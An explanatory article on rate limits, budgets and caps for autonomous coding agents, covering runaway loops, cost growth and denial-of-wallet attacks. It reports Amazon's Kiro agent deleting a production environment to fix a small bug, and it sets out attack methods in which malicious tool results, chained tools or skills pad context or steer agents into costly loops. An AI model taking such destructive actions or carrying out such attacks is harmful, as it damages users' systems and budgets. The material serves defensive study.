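# Rate limits on tool calls, agent spawns and file writes in autonomous coding agents

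## What is a rate limit on a coding agent, and where can it act?

A coding agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses and runs tools to carry out a software task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. A developer types a request such as "fix the failing tests", and the agent reads files, edits them, runs commands and looks at the output until it has an answer. It can also start other agents to do part of the job. Once the developer has approved the tools in advance, the agent does all of this unattended, and faster than a person could follow on the screen.

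A rate limit is a maximum number of actions per unit of time, such as 30 shell commands a minute. People also use the term loosely for any limit on what an agent may do, which can cause problems because a rate limit doesn't cap the total. An agent that stays within 30 commands a minute can still run 14,400 in an eight-hour night. Preventing that requires a different kind of limit, such as a cap on total commands. Where a limit acts in the agent's working cycle determines whether it prevents an action or only records it.

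### One trip round the loop

The model in a coding agent only reads and writes text. It retains nothing between calls, so the agent program has to send the full context every time. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, this context consists of the standing instructions, the project notes, every earlier message and tool result, and anything new. Providers measure and bill this text in tokens, which are usually short words or pieces of longer ones.

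The model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call. A tool is an operation that the agent program offers to the model, with a name, a description and a list of parameters. Codex's shell tool, for example, takes a command, a working directory and a timeout (Bolin 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). Other tools read files, write them, search the web or start another agent. Tools from outside the agent program usually connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking to things like databases and browsers. Codex's sandbox, which restricts what a shell command can reach, does not cover MCP tools, so they have to provide their own safeguards.

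The agent program runs each tool the model requests, appends the output to the context and calls the model again. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the example of a request to fix the failing tests in a file, auth.ts. On the first call, the model asks to run the test suite, and three tests fail. On the second, it asks to read the source file and the test file. On the third, it edits the source file and reruns the tests, which all pass. On the fourth, it returns plain text with no tool request, which ends the run. The run takes four model calls and five tool calls, so the effect of a limit of five depends on which kind of call it counts. Vendors also define a turn differently. Anthropic defines it as one round trip between model and tools, while Bolin defines it as everything between the user's message and the final answer, which can include hundreds of tool calls.

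This cycle doesn't track time or count calls, and it ends when the model responds without requesting a tool. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents can cap the number of turns and the cost, but it sets neither cap by default. Anthropic considers that fine for well-scoped tasks but warns that a request like "improve this codebase" can run long. A person who must approve every tool call is also a kind of rate limit, which approving tools in advance removes.

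*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the bounds that can substitute for a rate limit: maximum turns, timeouts, retry limits, budgets and recursion limits. The paper adds that a bound works only if it covers the path that repeats. For example, a limit on an inner loop does not stop an outer loop from restarting it.

One of the tools starts another agent, called a subagent, which runs the same loop with its own context and model calls. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, only a summary of the subagent's work goes back to the agent that started it. Starting a subagent, or an agent spawn, therefore adds a new stream of model and tool calls, while a file edit adds a single action.

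### Where a control can act

A control can act before the model call, before the tool call, after the tool call, or on the bill.

Either the agent program or the model's provider can refuse a model call before it runs. Providers routinely do this. For example, the Claude API, through which programs call Anthropic's models, limits requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. According to Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API*, a customer who exceeds any of these limits gets an error and is told how long to wait. Refusing at this point saves the entire cost of the call. However, the provider's limit is poorly suited to controlling one agent, because the whole organization shares the allowance and a single runaway agent can use up what everyone else needs.

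A pre-tool check runs after the model has requested a tool call but before the agent program carries it out. Claude Code users can add one with a hook, a script that the agent program runs at a fixed point in the loop. Anthropic gives the example of a subagent that may only read from a database, where a short script blocks any shell command that contains a word such as DELETE or UPDATE. A script in the same position could also count commands and refuse the thirty-first in a minute. This would stop the command from running, but the model would already have used the tokens needed to request it.

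After a tool call, when the command has run or the file has been written, a hook can log the action, count it or send an alert. The agent program can also shorten the output before the model reads it. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) put their defences against deliberate overspending at this point, arguing that a tool result costs money again on every later model call that includes it.

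At the billing level, providers set spend limits, which have their own section in Anthropic's *Rate limits*, and an operator can set an alert for when spending passes a chosen amount. The alert arrives after the money is spent and doesn't stop the agent by itself. It is useful for catching slow overspending that nobody thought to cap, but close to useless against an agent that spends a week's budget overnight, because nobody reads the message until the run is over.

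### Kinds of limit

A rate limit caps how many actions an agent can take in a given period. If an agent re-runs a failing test once a second, a limit of 30 shell commands a minute stops it after 30 seconds. If each test run takes three seconds, the agent makes only 20 calls a minute and never reaches the limit. The counting method also matters. Anthropic warns that a limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one request a second, so a short burst can fail even when the minute's total is low.

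A total cap limits the number of actions in a whole run, however slowly the agent takes them. A cap of 200 shell commands stops the three-second test loop after ten minutes. Too low a cap cuts off legitimate work. In the auth.ts example, a cap of two turns would have stopped the agent after it read the files but before it fixed anything.

A budget is a total cap stated in tokens or money. For example, a developer might set a $20 budget for an agent refactoring a module overnight. A budget accounts for the size of each step, whereas a limit on calls treats a command that prints ten thousand lines the same as one that prints a single line. In Claude Code, the budget includes what subagents spend. According to Anthropic, once spending reaches the cap, the program starts no new subagents and stops any still running in the background.

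A concurrency limit caps how many agents run at once. Say a developer asks for a review of 50 files with one subagent per file. Claude Code's default limit is 20, so the twenty-first spawn fails until one of the first 20 finishes. Codex had a default of six open agents as of June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*. These limits keep the machine usable and slow spending.

A limit on nesting depth caps how many layers of subagents can exist below the first agent. A review agent might start a subagent for each suspected bug, and each of those might start its own subagents to reproduce the bug. By default, Claude Code allows three layers below the main conversation and Codex allows one. OpenAI advises against raising Codex's limit without a specific need, because a broadly worded instruction can then lead to repeated rounds of new agents.

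Limits on concurrency and depth don't cap the total number of subagents. If 20 subagents run at a time and each takes five minutes, a session can run 240 an hour without breaking either limit. Claude Code also used to cap the total at 200 subagents per session. Anthropic removed that cap in August 2026 so that long sessions could keep starting new subagents, but kept the limits on concurrency and depth.

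### Why long runs cost more than proportionally

Suppose an agent starts with a prompt of P tokens, and each tool result adds T tokens that stay in the context. The first model call reads P tokens, the second reads P + T, the third P + 2T, and the Nth reads P + (N − 1)T. Adding these up gives the total input over N calls:

N·P + T·N(N − 1)/2

Zhang and colleagues use this formula and assume, for simplicity, that all tool results are the same size and that nothing else makes the context grow. In practice, the model's own messages also stay in the context, so the real total is higher if nothing shortens the context.

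If the starting prompt is P = 10,000 tokens and each tool result adds T = 2,000, the model reads 2.95 million tokens over 50 calls: 500,000 from re-reading the prompt and 2.45 million from re-reading tool results. Over 100 calls it reads 10.9 million, so doubling the number of calls multiplies the reading by 3.7. The hundredth call alone reads 208,000 tokens. A runaway agent stopped at call 50 has therefore read only about 27% of the tokens it would have read by call 100.

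Prompt caching makes the re-reading cheaper. The provider stores the work it has already done on the start of the context and charges less to reuse it, as long as the start is exactly the same as before. For Claude Opus 5.5, a model meant for long coding jobs, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists prices per million tokens of $4 for ordinary input, $5 for writing to the cache and $0.20 for reading from it. At those prices, the example works out as follows, excluding the cost of output and assuming that every re-read uses the cache.

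| Model calls | Input tokens read | Input cost without caching | Input cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190,000 | $0.76 | $0.17 |
| 50 | 2.95 million | $11.80 | $1.11 |
| 100 | 10.9 million | $43.60 | $3.18 |
| 200 | 41.8 million | $167.20 | $10.32 |

Caching cuts the cost of the 50-call run by more than 90%, but going from 100 calls to 200 still more than triples the cost. Anthropic charges a low price for cached tokens on every call, so the bill keeps a quadratic term. Bolin writes that cache hits make the cost of running the model linear rather than quadratic, which is right about the computing work but not about Anthropic's bill.

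The discount is also temporary, because by default a cache entry expires five minutes after its last use. If a slow build delays the agent longer than that, the next call has to process the entire context again, which costs about $1.04 for 208,000 tokens instead of 5 cents with the cache intact. A rate limiter that makes the agent wait six minutes adds the same cost.

Compaction shortens the context by replacing older history with a summary. The agent program does this when the context nears the model's maximum, and the context then starts growing again. Over a very long run, the total number of tokens read rises roughly in line with the number of calls, but each call still reads a lot. If the program compacts at 200,000 tokens and gets down to 20,000, the average call reads about 110,000. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive compaction,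 so it's a good idea to put a rule like "stop after 20 attempts" in the agent program and not only in the prompt.

Splitting the work among subagents also shortens the contexts. Ten subagents that make ten calls each from the same 10,000-token start read 1.9 million tokens in total, compared with 10.9 million for one agent that makes all hundred calls. This is the best case, because a fresh subagent often has to gather background that is already in its parent's context. OpenAI tells Codex users to expect subagent workflows to use more tokens than comparable single-agent runs.

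## Why do coding agents run away, and why is that a safety problem?

A runaway is a run that keeps calling tools, models or other agents with no effective limit to stop it. This can happen without an attacker, because a run continues as long as anything keeps the model requesting tools or keeps the program around it calling the model again.

### Accidental causes

The simplest cause is a failing step that the program retries forever. Hou and colleagues give the example of LiteRAG, an open-source project in which a planning routine asks a model for a plan and tries to parse the answer. If parsing fails, the code discards the error and asks again. It also asks again if the plan parses but fails a later check. The code doesn't track the number of attempts or the time spent, so a model that can't produce the expected format will keep failing, with every call charged in full.

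A coding agent can get stuck in a loop even when its own program has no bugs. Suppose a test fails because the machine has no database password. The agent edits the source and reruns the test, but no edit can make it pass, and each failure prompts the agent to try another.

Another common fault is an exit that depends on the model's own output. The main example from Hou and colleagues comes from bisheng, an open-source project with a wrapper for models from the Chinese company Moonshot. In outline, the code does this:

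```
repeat while the model's last reply ended in a tool request:
    send the whole message history to the model
    for each tool request in the reply:
        if it is a web search: add the reply and a tool message to the history
        otherwise: leave this inner loop
```

This loop ends only when the model stops requesting tools. As long as it requests searches, the history grows and the code resends all of it. If it requests any other tool, the code leaves the inner loop, but the outer loop's condition still holds, so the model receives the same history again and may well make the same request. Hou and colleagues don't count the exit condition as a limit, because nothing guarantees that the model will ever meet it, though a reviewer could easily mistake it for one. They found a variant in an assistant published by NVIDIA. When the model returns an empty reply, the code adds a message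 requesting a real one and calls the model again, with no cap on the number of retries.

Agents can also keep handing work back to each other. For example, a coding agent sends a patch to a reviewing agent, the reviewer asks for a change, and the coding agent replies with a new patch. Each message gives the other agent a legitimate reason to reply, and no step fails. AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for conversations between agents, lets the developer set a maximum number of turns or a test that recognizes a closing message. The test is weaker because it works only if an agent writes the closing message. An agent can also delegate to many others at once, and together they can exceed a budget even though each of them checks it.

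Growing context mainly adds to the cost of a run, but in some programs a full context also triggers a new loop. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) records a Claude Code user who spent $235 in four days on a compaction loop. In another case, a single image encoded as text overflowed the context by a factor of 31. In a third, a component that used a model to observe an agent's work sent that model up to 2 million tokens in one call. Trimming the record of earlier steps can also cause problems. A maintainer of the agent library smolagents declined to do it, arguing that it would introduce errors nobody would notice.

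### Unbounded loops in published code

To find out how often such loops occur in real projects, Hou and colleagues scanned 6,549 Python repositories on GitHub that build on one of eight agent frameworks. Their tool, IAL-Scan (for "infinite agentic loop"), analyzes source code without running it. This is harder than searching for loop statements, because developers often create an agent's loop without writing one. In LangGraph, for example, they declare steps and the connections between them, and the loop appears only in the resulting graph.

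IAL-Scan therefore translates each framework's steps, calls and limits into a common form and builds a graph from them. It looks for cycles that a run can reach and that either make costly calls or add to the stored history, then checks whether any limit covers them. The scan produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. A language model filtered out those that looked harmless, and two authors independently reviewed the remaining 74. They confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects.

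| Pattern | Confirmed failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Conversation between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow cycle without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the loop without a limit | 7 | 2 |
| Feedback through a runner, delegation or an evaluator | 5 | 4 |

The 47 projects are only 0.7% of those scanned, but IAL-Scan looks just for faults visible in the code's structure. It would not flag the agent with the missing password, whose program may be sound. It also misses some of the faults it looks for. Hou and colleagues ran two other methods on the 264 projects with candidates, and the extra alerts led them to seven more failures.

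However, a confirmed failure in this study means that two people read the code and agreed that the loop could run without limit, not that any user has seen it do so. The study measures how often developers write code that allows runaways, and I would not infer from it that actual runaways are either common or rare.

One of the two other methods was Codex, which had three minutes per project. It found 50 of the 68 failures but raised 140 alerts, and it hit the time or error limit in 75 projects. The comparison favors IAL-Scan because the 68 failures are the ones IAL-Scan found. Even so, asking a coding agent to look for endless loops in a project seems useful, though far from sufficient.

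The most important lesson for anyone setting limits is that outer loops need them as well as inner ones. The worst case is the product of the limits at each level, so it is unbounded if any level has no limit. Suppose an evaluating program calls a coding agent that may take at most 20 turns, rejects the result and calls the agent again. The agent's count restarts with each call, so after 50 rejections it may have taken 1,000 turns without exceeding its limit. Capping the outer loop at three attempts would reduce the worst case to 60 turns.

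Khan's catalogue includes a related case from Mastra, another agent framework, whose token limiter did not run on each pass of the loop. Conversely, all six of IAL-Scan's false alarms were loops with an effective limit in a form the tool did not detect, such as a framework's default of three iterations. Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks enforce limits at the level where the repetition arises and supply default budgets, so developers don't have to remember to add them.

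### Overruns that users have reported

Khan, an independent researcher, worked from bug reports instead of code. The catalogue covers 21 agent projects on GitHub, each with at least 1,000 stars and either a budget or token limit or a bug report about runaway costs. Khan searched their issue trackers for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidate reports. Each report had to state a loss in money or tokens, describe a specific mechanism, or include a maintainer's acknowledgment of the problem.

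Of the 110 entries, 63 are confirmed overruns, in which a user reported excess costs that others could reproduce. In another 28, a maintainer acknowledged that a budget feature was missing or broken. The rest are 14 requests for such a feature and 5 borderline cases. Khan sorted all 110 entries into eight groups by mechanism.

| Group | Entries | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
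| Poor visibility of costs | 22 | 9 |
| Context growth | 13 | 7 |
| Storage growth | 13 | 5 |
| No working budget feature | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 | 6 |
| Provider settings silently dropped | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media that inflate costs | 6 | 2 |

A second person classified the entries without seeing Khan's choices. Khan reports their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

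κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The raters agreed on 101 of 113 ratings of report type (a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a feature request or a maintainer's comment). Chance would have produced agreement on about 35%, so kappa is 0.837, which is high.

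For the eight groups, kappa was only 0.44. The raters reliably identified only two of them, poor visibility of costs (0.78) and media (0.65). Another careful reader might therefore put many of the 27 retry loops in other groups. The catalogue supports the claim that retry loops are a common kind of report, but not that they make up a quarter of all overruns. The figure of 63 also needs some caution, because Khan decided which cases counted as confirmed overruns in a separate step, to which the high kappa doesn't directly apply.

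The catalogue shows that overruns recur across independently built projects, but not how often they happen, because Khan chose projects partly for having the problem and had no count of the runs in which nothing went wrong. Entries rose from 18 for 2023 to 52 for 2025, but the number of agents in use also grew.

As a check, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without filtering for cost problems and found 63 candidate reports in 12 of them (the match with the other 63 is a coincidence). The original search terms are therefore less likely to have created the pattern. But only one person coded this sample, and fewer than half of the reports had evidence from the full discussion.

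Khan also notes that the catalogue contains no case in which something prevented an overrun before a user paid for it. This is little evidence about whether limits work, since people rarely file a bug report when a limit succeeds. The catalogue also has little evidence about coding agents in particular. Aider, gpt-engineer, Claude Code and Codex account for 11 of the 110 entries, and most of the others come from general frameworks.

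### A slow runaway and a fast one

Albergotti (2026) describes a slow runaway first-hand in *AI makes mistakes, too*. Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, had asked Codex to revive an ambitious project on a Mac Mini. The agent went over the same data repeatedly while Albergotti was in Europe with a poor connection and wasn't checking on it. The account kept buying credit in $5 increments, more than 20 times on some days, for a total of just under $500. OpenAI gave no refund. Codex's explanation was that the agent had taken its prompt too literally, but a model's account of its own behavior is weak evidence about the cause.

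Twenty top-ups a day come to about $4 an hour. A limit on calls per minute that was high enough for normal work could easily have allowed that spending. A cap on automatic top-ups would have stopped it, but Albergotti had never set one.

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a September report from Google's security consultancy, describes companies giving agents the power to make API calls and change production systems. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) summarizes one of the report's case studies, in which an accounting agent, not a coding agent, got into a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls in less than an hour. It ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions, with no attacker involved.

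In *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, a second-hand account of the same case, Churchill (2026) adds that the trouble began when a formatting tool failed on a corrupted record. If so, the agent kept trying to fix a failed tool call, which can happen just as easily in a coding agent. The agent made more than four calls a second and spent over $800 a minute. Someone who took ten minutes to react to an alert would still have lost more than $8,000.

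### Is this more than cost control?

When an agent runs away in a personal project in a sandbox, the problem seems to be cost rather than safety. Most of the harm in these reports is a bill, usually a modest one. The largest loss in Khan's catalogue is about $2,150, and a prepaid account without automatic top-ups would have contained Albergotti's loss. The case for treating runaway agents as only a cost problem is weaker once an agent can act on systems that other people use.

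A runaway agent is a safety problem partly because it repeats its side effects. An agent that opens a support ticket or sends an email a hundred times creates a hundred tickets or emails, although writing the same contents to a file a hundred times leaves only one file. A dollar budget limits this poorly because the actions can be cheap. At the cached prices in the earlier example, $20 pays for almost 290 model calls, excluding output costs, and each call can request at least one action. Hou and colleagues list file writes, database updates and ticket creation as actions that agents may perform, but they don't count repeated side effects among the impacts of their 68 failures. The argument therefore rests mostly on reasoning, plus the transactions that the accounting agent disrupted.

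Runaway agents also use up services that others depend on. Hou and colleagues judged that 65 of the 68 failures could tie up a model service and that five could exhaust the rate limit of an outside tool. They based this on what the code could do, not on recorded outages, but such outages are plausible wherever a whole organization shares one provider allowance.

The most important safety concern is that an agent can act faster than a person can review its work. A person who spent ten seconds on each of the accounting agent's 15,000 calls would need about 42 hours to check less than an hour of work. A rate limit helps, but only partly. At 30 commands a minute, a reviewer has two seconds for each, which is too little to judge them but may be enough to notice that something is wrong and stop the run. This applies to any mistake that takes many steps, whether or not the agent is in a loop.

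A sudden rise in token use can also signal an attack. The earlier March edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) advises security teams to set alerts for spikes in the ratio of input to output tokens. Such a spike may indicate a denial-of-service attempt or prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that the model will read.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, treats uncontrolled resource use as a security problem. Its 2026 list for language-model applications ranks "unbounded consumption" sixth, up from tenth in 2025, according to SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption*. The category covers both deliberate attacks and accidents in applications that lack proper controls on the resources they use. SC Media links the higher rank to growing concern about exhausted resources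 and budgets, which is not the same as a measured rise in harm.

A rate limit isn't enough to control spending. In OWASP's example, the cost of a turn climbs from about $0.001 at the start of a session to about $0.50 by turn 100, but no single request is large enough to trigger a limit. If the rise is steady, the session costs about $25, and a dozen cost about $300. The 500-fold increase assumes a very short first prompt. The earlier coding example starts from 10,000 tokens, and its input grows about 21-fold over 100 calls.

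How a company classifies the problem also affects who deals with it. Jyotika Singh, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, says in TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* that security teams rarely watch cloud bills and finance teams rarely review how agents work. Forcepoint has a commercial interest here, but the point is plausible. If a company leaves runaways to its finance team, that team will mostly see them after the money is spent.

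### One destructive call is enough

Rate limits, total caps and budgets all let the first action through. This is a major weakness because a single action can do serious damage.

In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon Web Services asked Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to fix a small bug in Cost Explorer, the dashboard where customers track their cloud spending. Kiro deleted the production environment to rebuild it, and the service was down for 13 hours in one of the company's regions in mainland China. This account comes from Docker, which makes a sandbox for agents, a competing kind of safeguard. It draws on reporting by the *Financial Times*, which spoke to four people familiar with the incident.

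Amazon disputed the newspaper's interpretation and blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, rather than AI. Whichever explanation is right, a limit of 30 commands a minute, a cap of 200 commands or a budget of $20 would have allowed the deletion. Kiro had the engineer's full permissions, nobody had to approve the command, and the request took seconds. Narrower permissions or a required second approval could have prevented it, and Amazon did introduce mandatory peer review for access to production systems. A pre-tool check could also have refused the command, but only by examining what it would delete, rather than counting earlier commands.

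Deletions may well be the more common kind of damage. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 137 incidents in which AI systems caused real-world damage. In the text, 65 involve deleted data or destroyed code and 19 involve financial harm, such as runaway bills or trading losses, but a chart on the same page gives 69 and 10. Cyera sells data security, and publicly reported incidents are not a representative sample. Some of the deletions may have happened in loops that a limit would have cut short.

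## Can an attacker cause a flood on purpose?

Yes, and security researchers call this denial of wallet. The attacker spends little to trigger computation that the victim has to pay for. Unlike an ordinary denial-of-service attack, which aims to make a service unavailable, a denial-of-wallet attack can succeed while everything appears to work.

### From cloud functions to agents

*Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021) defined a threat to serverless computing in which a flood of requests runs up a developer's bill. In serverless computing, a developer uploads small functions, and a cloud provider runs one whenever a request comes in and charges only for what the functions use. A flood that would overwhelm a fixed server makes a serverless platform add capacity instead, and the developer pays for that capacity.

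Attackers had inflated cloud bills before, for example through click fraud, but Kelly and colleagues link this form of attack to the commercial serverless products that appeared around 2015. Their later paper, *DoWNet*, describes slow attacks called leeches, which send requests at a rate that could escape notice. A limit on requests per minute does little against a leech or a slow runaway, because both can stay under it.

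Coding agents are open to the same attack because their owners also pay by use. In the serverless case, the expensive requests come from the attacker, so the owner can try to block the sender, but in the agent attack that Zhang and colleagues studied, the victim's own agent makes them using the victim's account.

### What the attacker needs

Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker controls only the output of one remote tool, which the victim has already approved. The attacker may have published a malicious tool or broken into an honest one. The attack needs no password, no access to the victim's files or network, and no influence over the model or its provider. It also works on ordinary requests, such as looking up the weather or searching public documents.

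This kind of access is realistic. *Overthinking Loops in Agents* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that malicious MCP packages have already appeared on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages.

Suppose a document search returns 10,000 tokens, mostly padding, with a note that there are more matches on the next page. If the result arrives after the first of 50 model calls, the model reads it again on each of the other 49, which adds 490,000 input tokens. The note also gives the agent a reason to call the tool again, which returns another padded result. Total input then grows quadratically with the number of calls, as it does in a long run with no attacker.

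A budget limits the financial loss, but it also lets the attacker cause a denial of service. If padding uses up the budget, the agent stops before it finishes the real task.

### What the attacks inflate

Zhang and colleagues tested six attacks, four of which enlarge the input. The simplest returns similar amounts of padding each time. Another varies the format and size so that a filter for repeated text is less likely to catch it. A third starts with small results and enlarges them later. The fourth adjusts its results to stay below whatever limit seems to be in force.

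The fifth attack prompts the model to write long analyses, which is especially costly where providers charge more for output than for input. The sixth increases the number of turns by having several tools refer the agent to one another. Per-tool limits can miss this because the number of calls to each tool may look modest while the session keeps growing.

### How much the attacks cost

The main experiment had 243 runs, some of them benign, on six model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-Large, Llama-3.3-70B, Nemotron-120B and Qwen-3-235B. Zhang and colleagues also calculated the cost, at list prices, of 69 attack sessions and nine benign ones, including a few from outside the main experiment.

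| Type of session | Sessions with a price | Median cost | Highest cost | Sessions above $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 9 | $0.014 | $0.025 | 0 |
| Steady padding | 16 | $1.293 | $3.404 | 14 |
| Padding in varying formats | 14 | $1.074 | $2.994 | 12 |
| Small results that grow later | 19 | $0.582 | $0.715 | 17 |
| Padding adjusted to stay under a limit | 14 | $0.083 | $1.368 | 5 |
| Long model output | 3 | $0.062 | $0.808 | 1 |
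| Several tools in a chain | 3 | $0.359 | $1.066 | 2 |

Of the 69 attack sessions, 51 cost more than $0.10. The most expensive cost $3.40, 136 times as much as the most expensive benign session. At the attack average of $0.82, a company that ran 10,000 sessions would spend $8,200 a day if it ran them daily. These figures exclude discounts for cached input. In a separate test, caching halved the cost on one provider and reduced it by less than 1% on another.

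In the paper's most striking result, a single run of Mistral-Large with steady padding read 14,293 times as many input tokens as its first call. The median for that combination was 4,337. These ratios look more alarming than they are, because any session with many calls will read far more than its first call did. Each run also started from a request of only 2 to 10 tokens, so the first call was probably very short. Benign runs had medians of 1 to 55 times the first call, depending on the model. The 100-call coding run described earlier, which involved no attack, would have a ratio of 1,090.

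The attacks did not always work. On Llama-3.3-70B, all nine runs with steady padding ended within two turns, and their median was 40 times the first call, compared with 42 times for benign runs. With padding in varying formats, the median was 1 times the first call, but one of the 11 runs reached 2,437 times. An operator therefore can't rely on the model to stop early.

Most of the extra cost seems to come from keeping the agent running for more turns. Across combinations of model and attack, the correlation between average input growth and average number of turns was 0.79. Zhang and colleagues also compared attack and benign sessions on two newer models, where each session had exactly four turns and four tool calls. Steady padding then cost only 25% to 31% more than the benign task. The attack with small early results cost about the same as the benign task on one model and 12% less on the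 other, presumably because it had no time to grow. This is a good reason to cap the number of turns, although four turns is very short for a coding agent.

The six model families in the main experiment are older than the leading models in use at the end of 2026. Newer models might stop a pointless sequence of calls sooner, or they might continue it longer because they are better at long tasks. Zhang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which stronger tool use sometimes went with weaker resistance to attacks. The mechanism doesn't depend on the model's age, but the dollar figures and multiples may not apply to newer models.

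### Keeping, dropping or compressing old results

Removing old tool results is an obvious way to stop the model from rereading them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing three policies. The first kept every earlier result in full. The second kept the latest result but replaced earlier ones with a short note of where they came from. The third replaced earlier results with short factual summaries, which the agent program produced using fixed rules instead of another model call.

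They ran each policy on two sets of 12 tasks with two providers, Groq and Mistral, for 144 planned sessions. In one set, each tool result repeated the facts gathered so far and added useless material. On Groq, keeping everything cost 22% more than dropping old results and 21% more than compressing them. On Mistral, it cost 36% more than dropping them and 30% more than compressing them.

In the other set, each step returned a different fact that the agent needed for its final answer. When old results were dropped, the agent completed only two of the 12 tasks with each provider. With compression, it completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other, and keeping everything also gave at least 10. The smolagents maintainer who refused to trim earlier steps for fear of hidden errors therefore had good reason to worry about deletion, but less reason to worry about careful compression.

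Compression saved only about a hundredth of a cent per session because the tasks were short. The savings should be larger in long runs, where the model rereads each result many more times. However, the tasks also suited compression, since fixed rules could pick out the facts that mattered. A coding agent may need one unusual line from a long build log, and it's much harder to write a rule that reliably keeps it.

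### Other attacks measured in 2026

Lee and colleagues gave the attacker more control than Zhang and colleagues did, including over the tools' names and descriptions. They built 14 malicious tools whose descriptions and results direct the agent from one call to the next until it returns to where it started. Each call looks reasonable, or at least trivial. They added these tools to 44 normal ones in Qwen-Code, a coding agent, and ran the agent on seven programming problems.

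With MiniMax-M2, average token use rose 142-fold, from 45,900 to 6.5 million, and the average run went from 82 seconds to 38 minutes. With DeepSeek-V3.2, token use rose only 5.5-fold. Some runs used up their whole allowance and produced nothing. Lee and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 turns per session, so a tighter cap would probably have produced much smaller increases. Malicious tools also made up almost a quarter of the tools, which is a lot for a real installation.

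They also tested a general-purpose agent on difficult science questions. Token use rose by a factor of 2.5 to 10.8, but most models' accuracy barely changed, so someone monitoring only the quality of the answers would have noticed little. On a set of programming tasks, however, three models fell below 10% accuracy. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful even if the agent completes its task, because the wasted spending is itself a harm.

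*Clawdrain* (Dong, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes an attack on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that users extend with "skills", packages of instructions and scripts. The malicious skill puts the agent through needless verification steps before giving the correct answer. The paper first reported six to seven times the normal token use with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its revised experiments, on three models, found 2.7 to 16.4 times the normal input.

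Some of the models wrote a small script to get through the verification, which reduced the text they had to generate. But they still had to reread the growing context at every step, so input stayed high. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the longest version of the attack cost $1.01, compared with $0.19 for a normal request, and the agent never returned the right answer. A user may see every repeated call in a chat window, but a scheduled run may show nothing until someone checks the logs or the bill.

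An attacker can also exhaust file storage. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, Luo, Dai and colleagues tested 20 open-source agents that run as web services and found 36 vulnerabilities in 16 of them. In these attacks, a remote user sends prompts that make the agent run out of memory or disk space. The service then stops responding, regardless of how much the tokens cost.

One of these agents limited the number of turns per session and stopped each download after 30 seconds, which kept each file to roughly 300 MB. But it never deleted the files, and an attacker could keep opening new sessions. About 34 downloads would fill the 10 GB disk that Luo and colleagues used as their default. AutoGPT, another of the agents, fixed a similar flaw by capping each download at 100 MB and each working directory at 1 GB, and by automatically deleting files after each task.

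### Why the multiples can't be ranked

These studies measured different things against different baselines. The table also includes *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which studies attacks delivered through tool results.

| Study | What the attacker controls | Quantity | Baseline | Largest multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | One tool's results | Input tokens in a session | First call of the same session | 14,293 |
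| Zhou and colleagues | A tool server's results | Output tokens | Benign runs | 658 |
| Lee and colleagues | 14 tools and their descriptions | All tokens, averaged over tasks | Same tasks without those tools | 142 |
| Dong and colleagues | One installed skill | Input tokens | A normal request to the same model | 16.4 |
| Luo and colleagues | The user's prompts | Memory and disk space | None | None |

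A multiple also depends on how many tokens the model normally uses. In the Qwen-Code test, GLM-4.6 used 33.8 million tokens under attack, five times as many as MiniMax-M2. But its multiple was lower, at 101 compared with 142, because it also used far more tokens on the normal tasks. For setting a budget, the total under attack matters more than the multiple.

Papers that repeat these numbers can also change their meaning. Zhang and colleagues describe the figure of 658 as growth in output tokens, while Chen and colleagues describe what is apparently the same result as growth in cost per query. The two would be equal only if the rest of the cost grew at the same rate.

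The experiments also don't show how often such attacks happen, because Zhang et al., Dong et al. and Luo et al. all attacked accounts or systems under their own control.

### Why checking a result doesn't limit its cost

The MCP standard recommends that an agent program check structured tool results against a schema, a description of the fields a result should contain. This catches malformed data, but all six attacks used results in a valid format. A schema can also limit the length of a piece of text, though not how many results arrive or how many times the model rereads them.

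Checking the content has a similar weakness. A prompt injection filter looks for text that diverts the agent from its task, such as an instruction to send someone a password. In a denial-of-wallet attack, the agent can stay on its task, and each result can be relevant and true. A 10,000-token test log may be useful on one occasion and a waste of money on another. Inspecting the log can't reveal its cost, because that depends on what the agent program does with the log afterwards.

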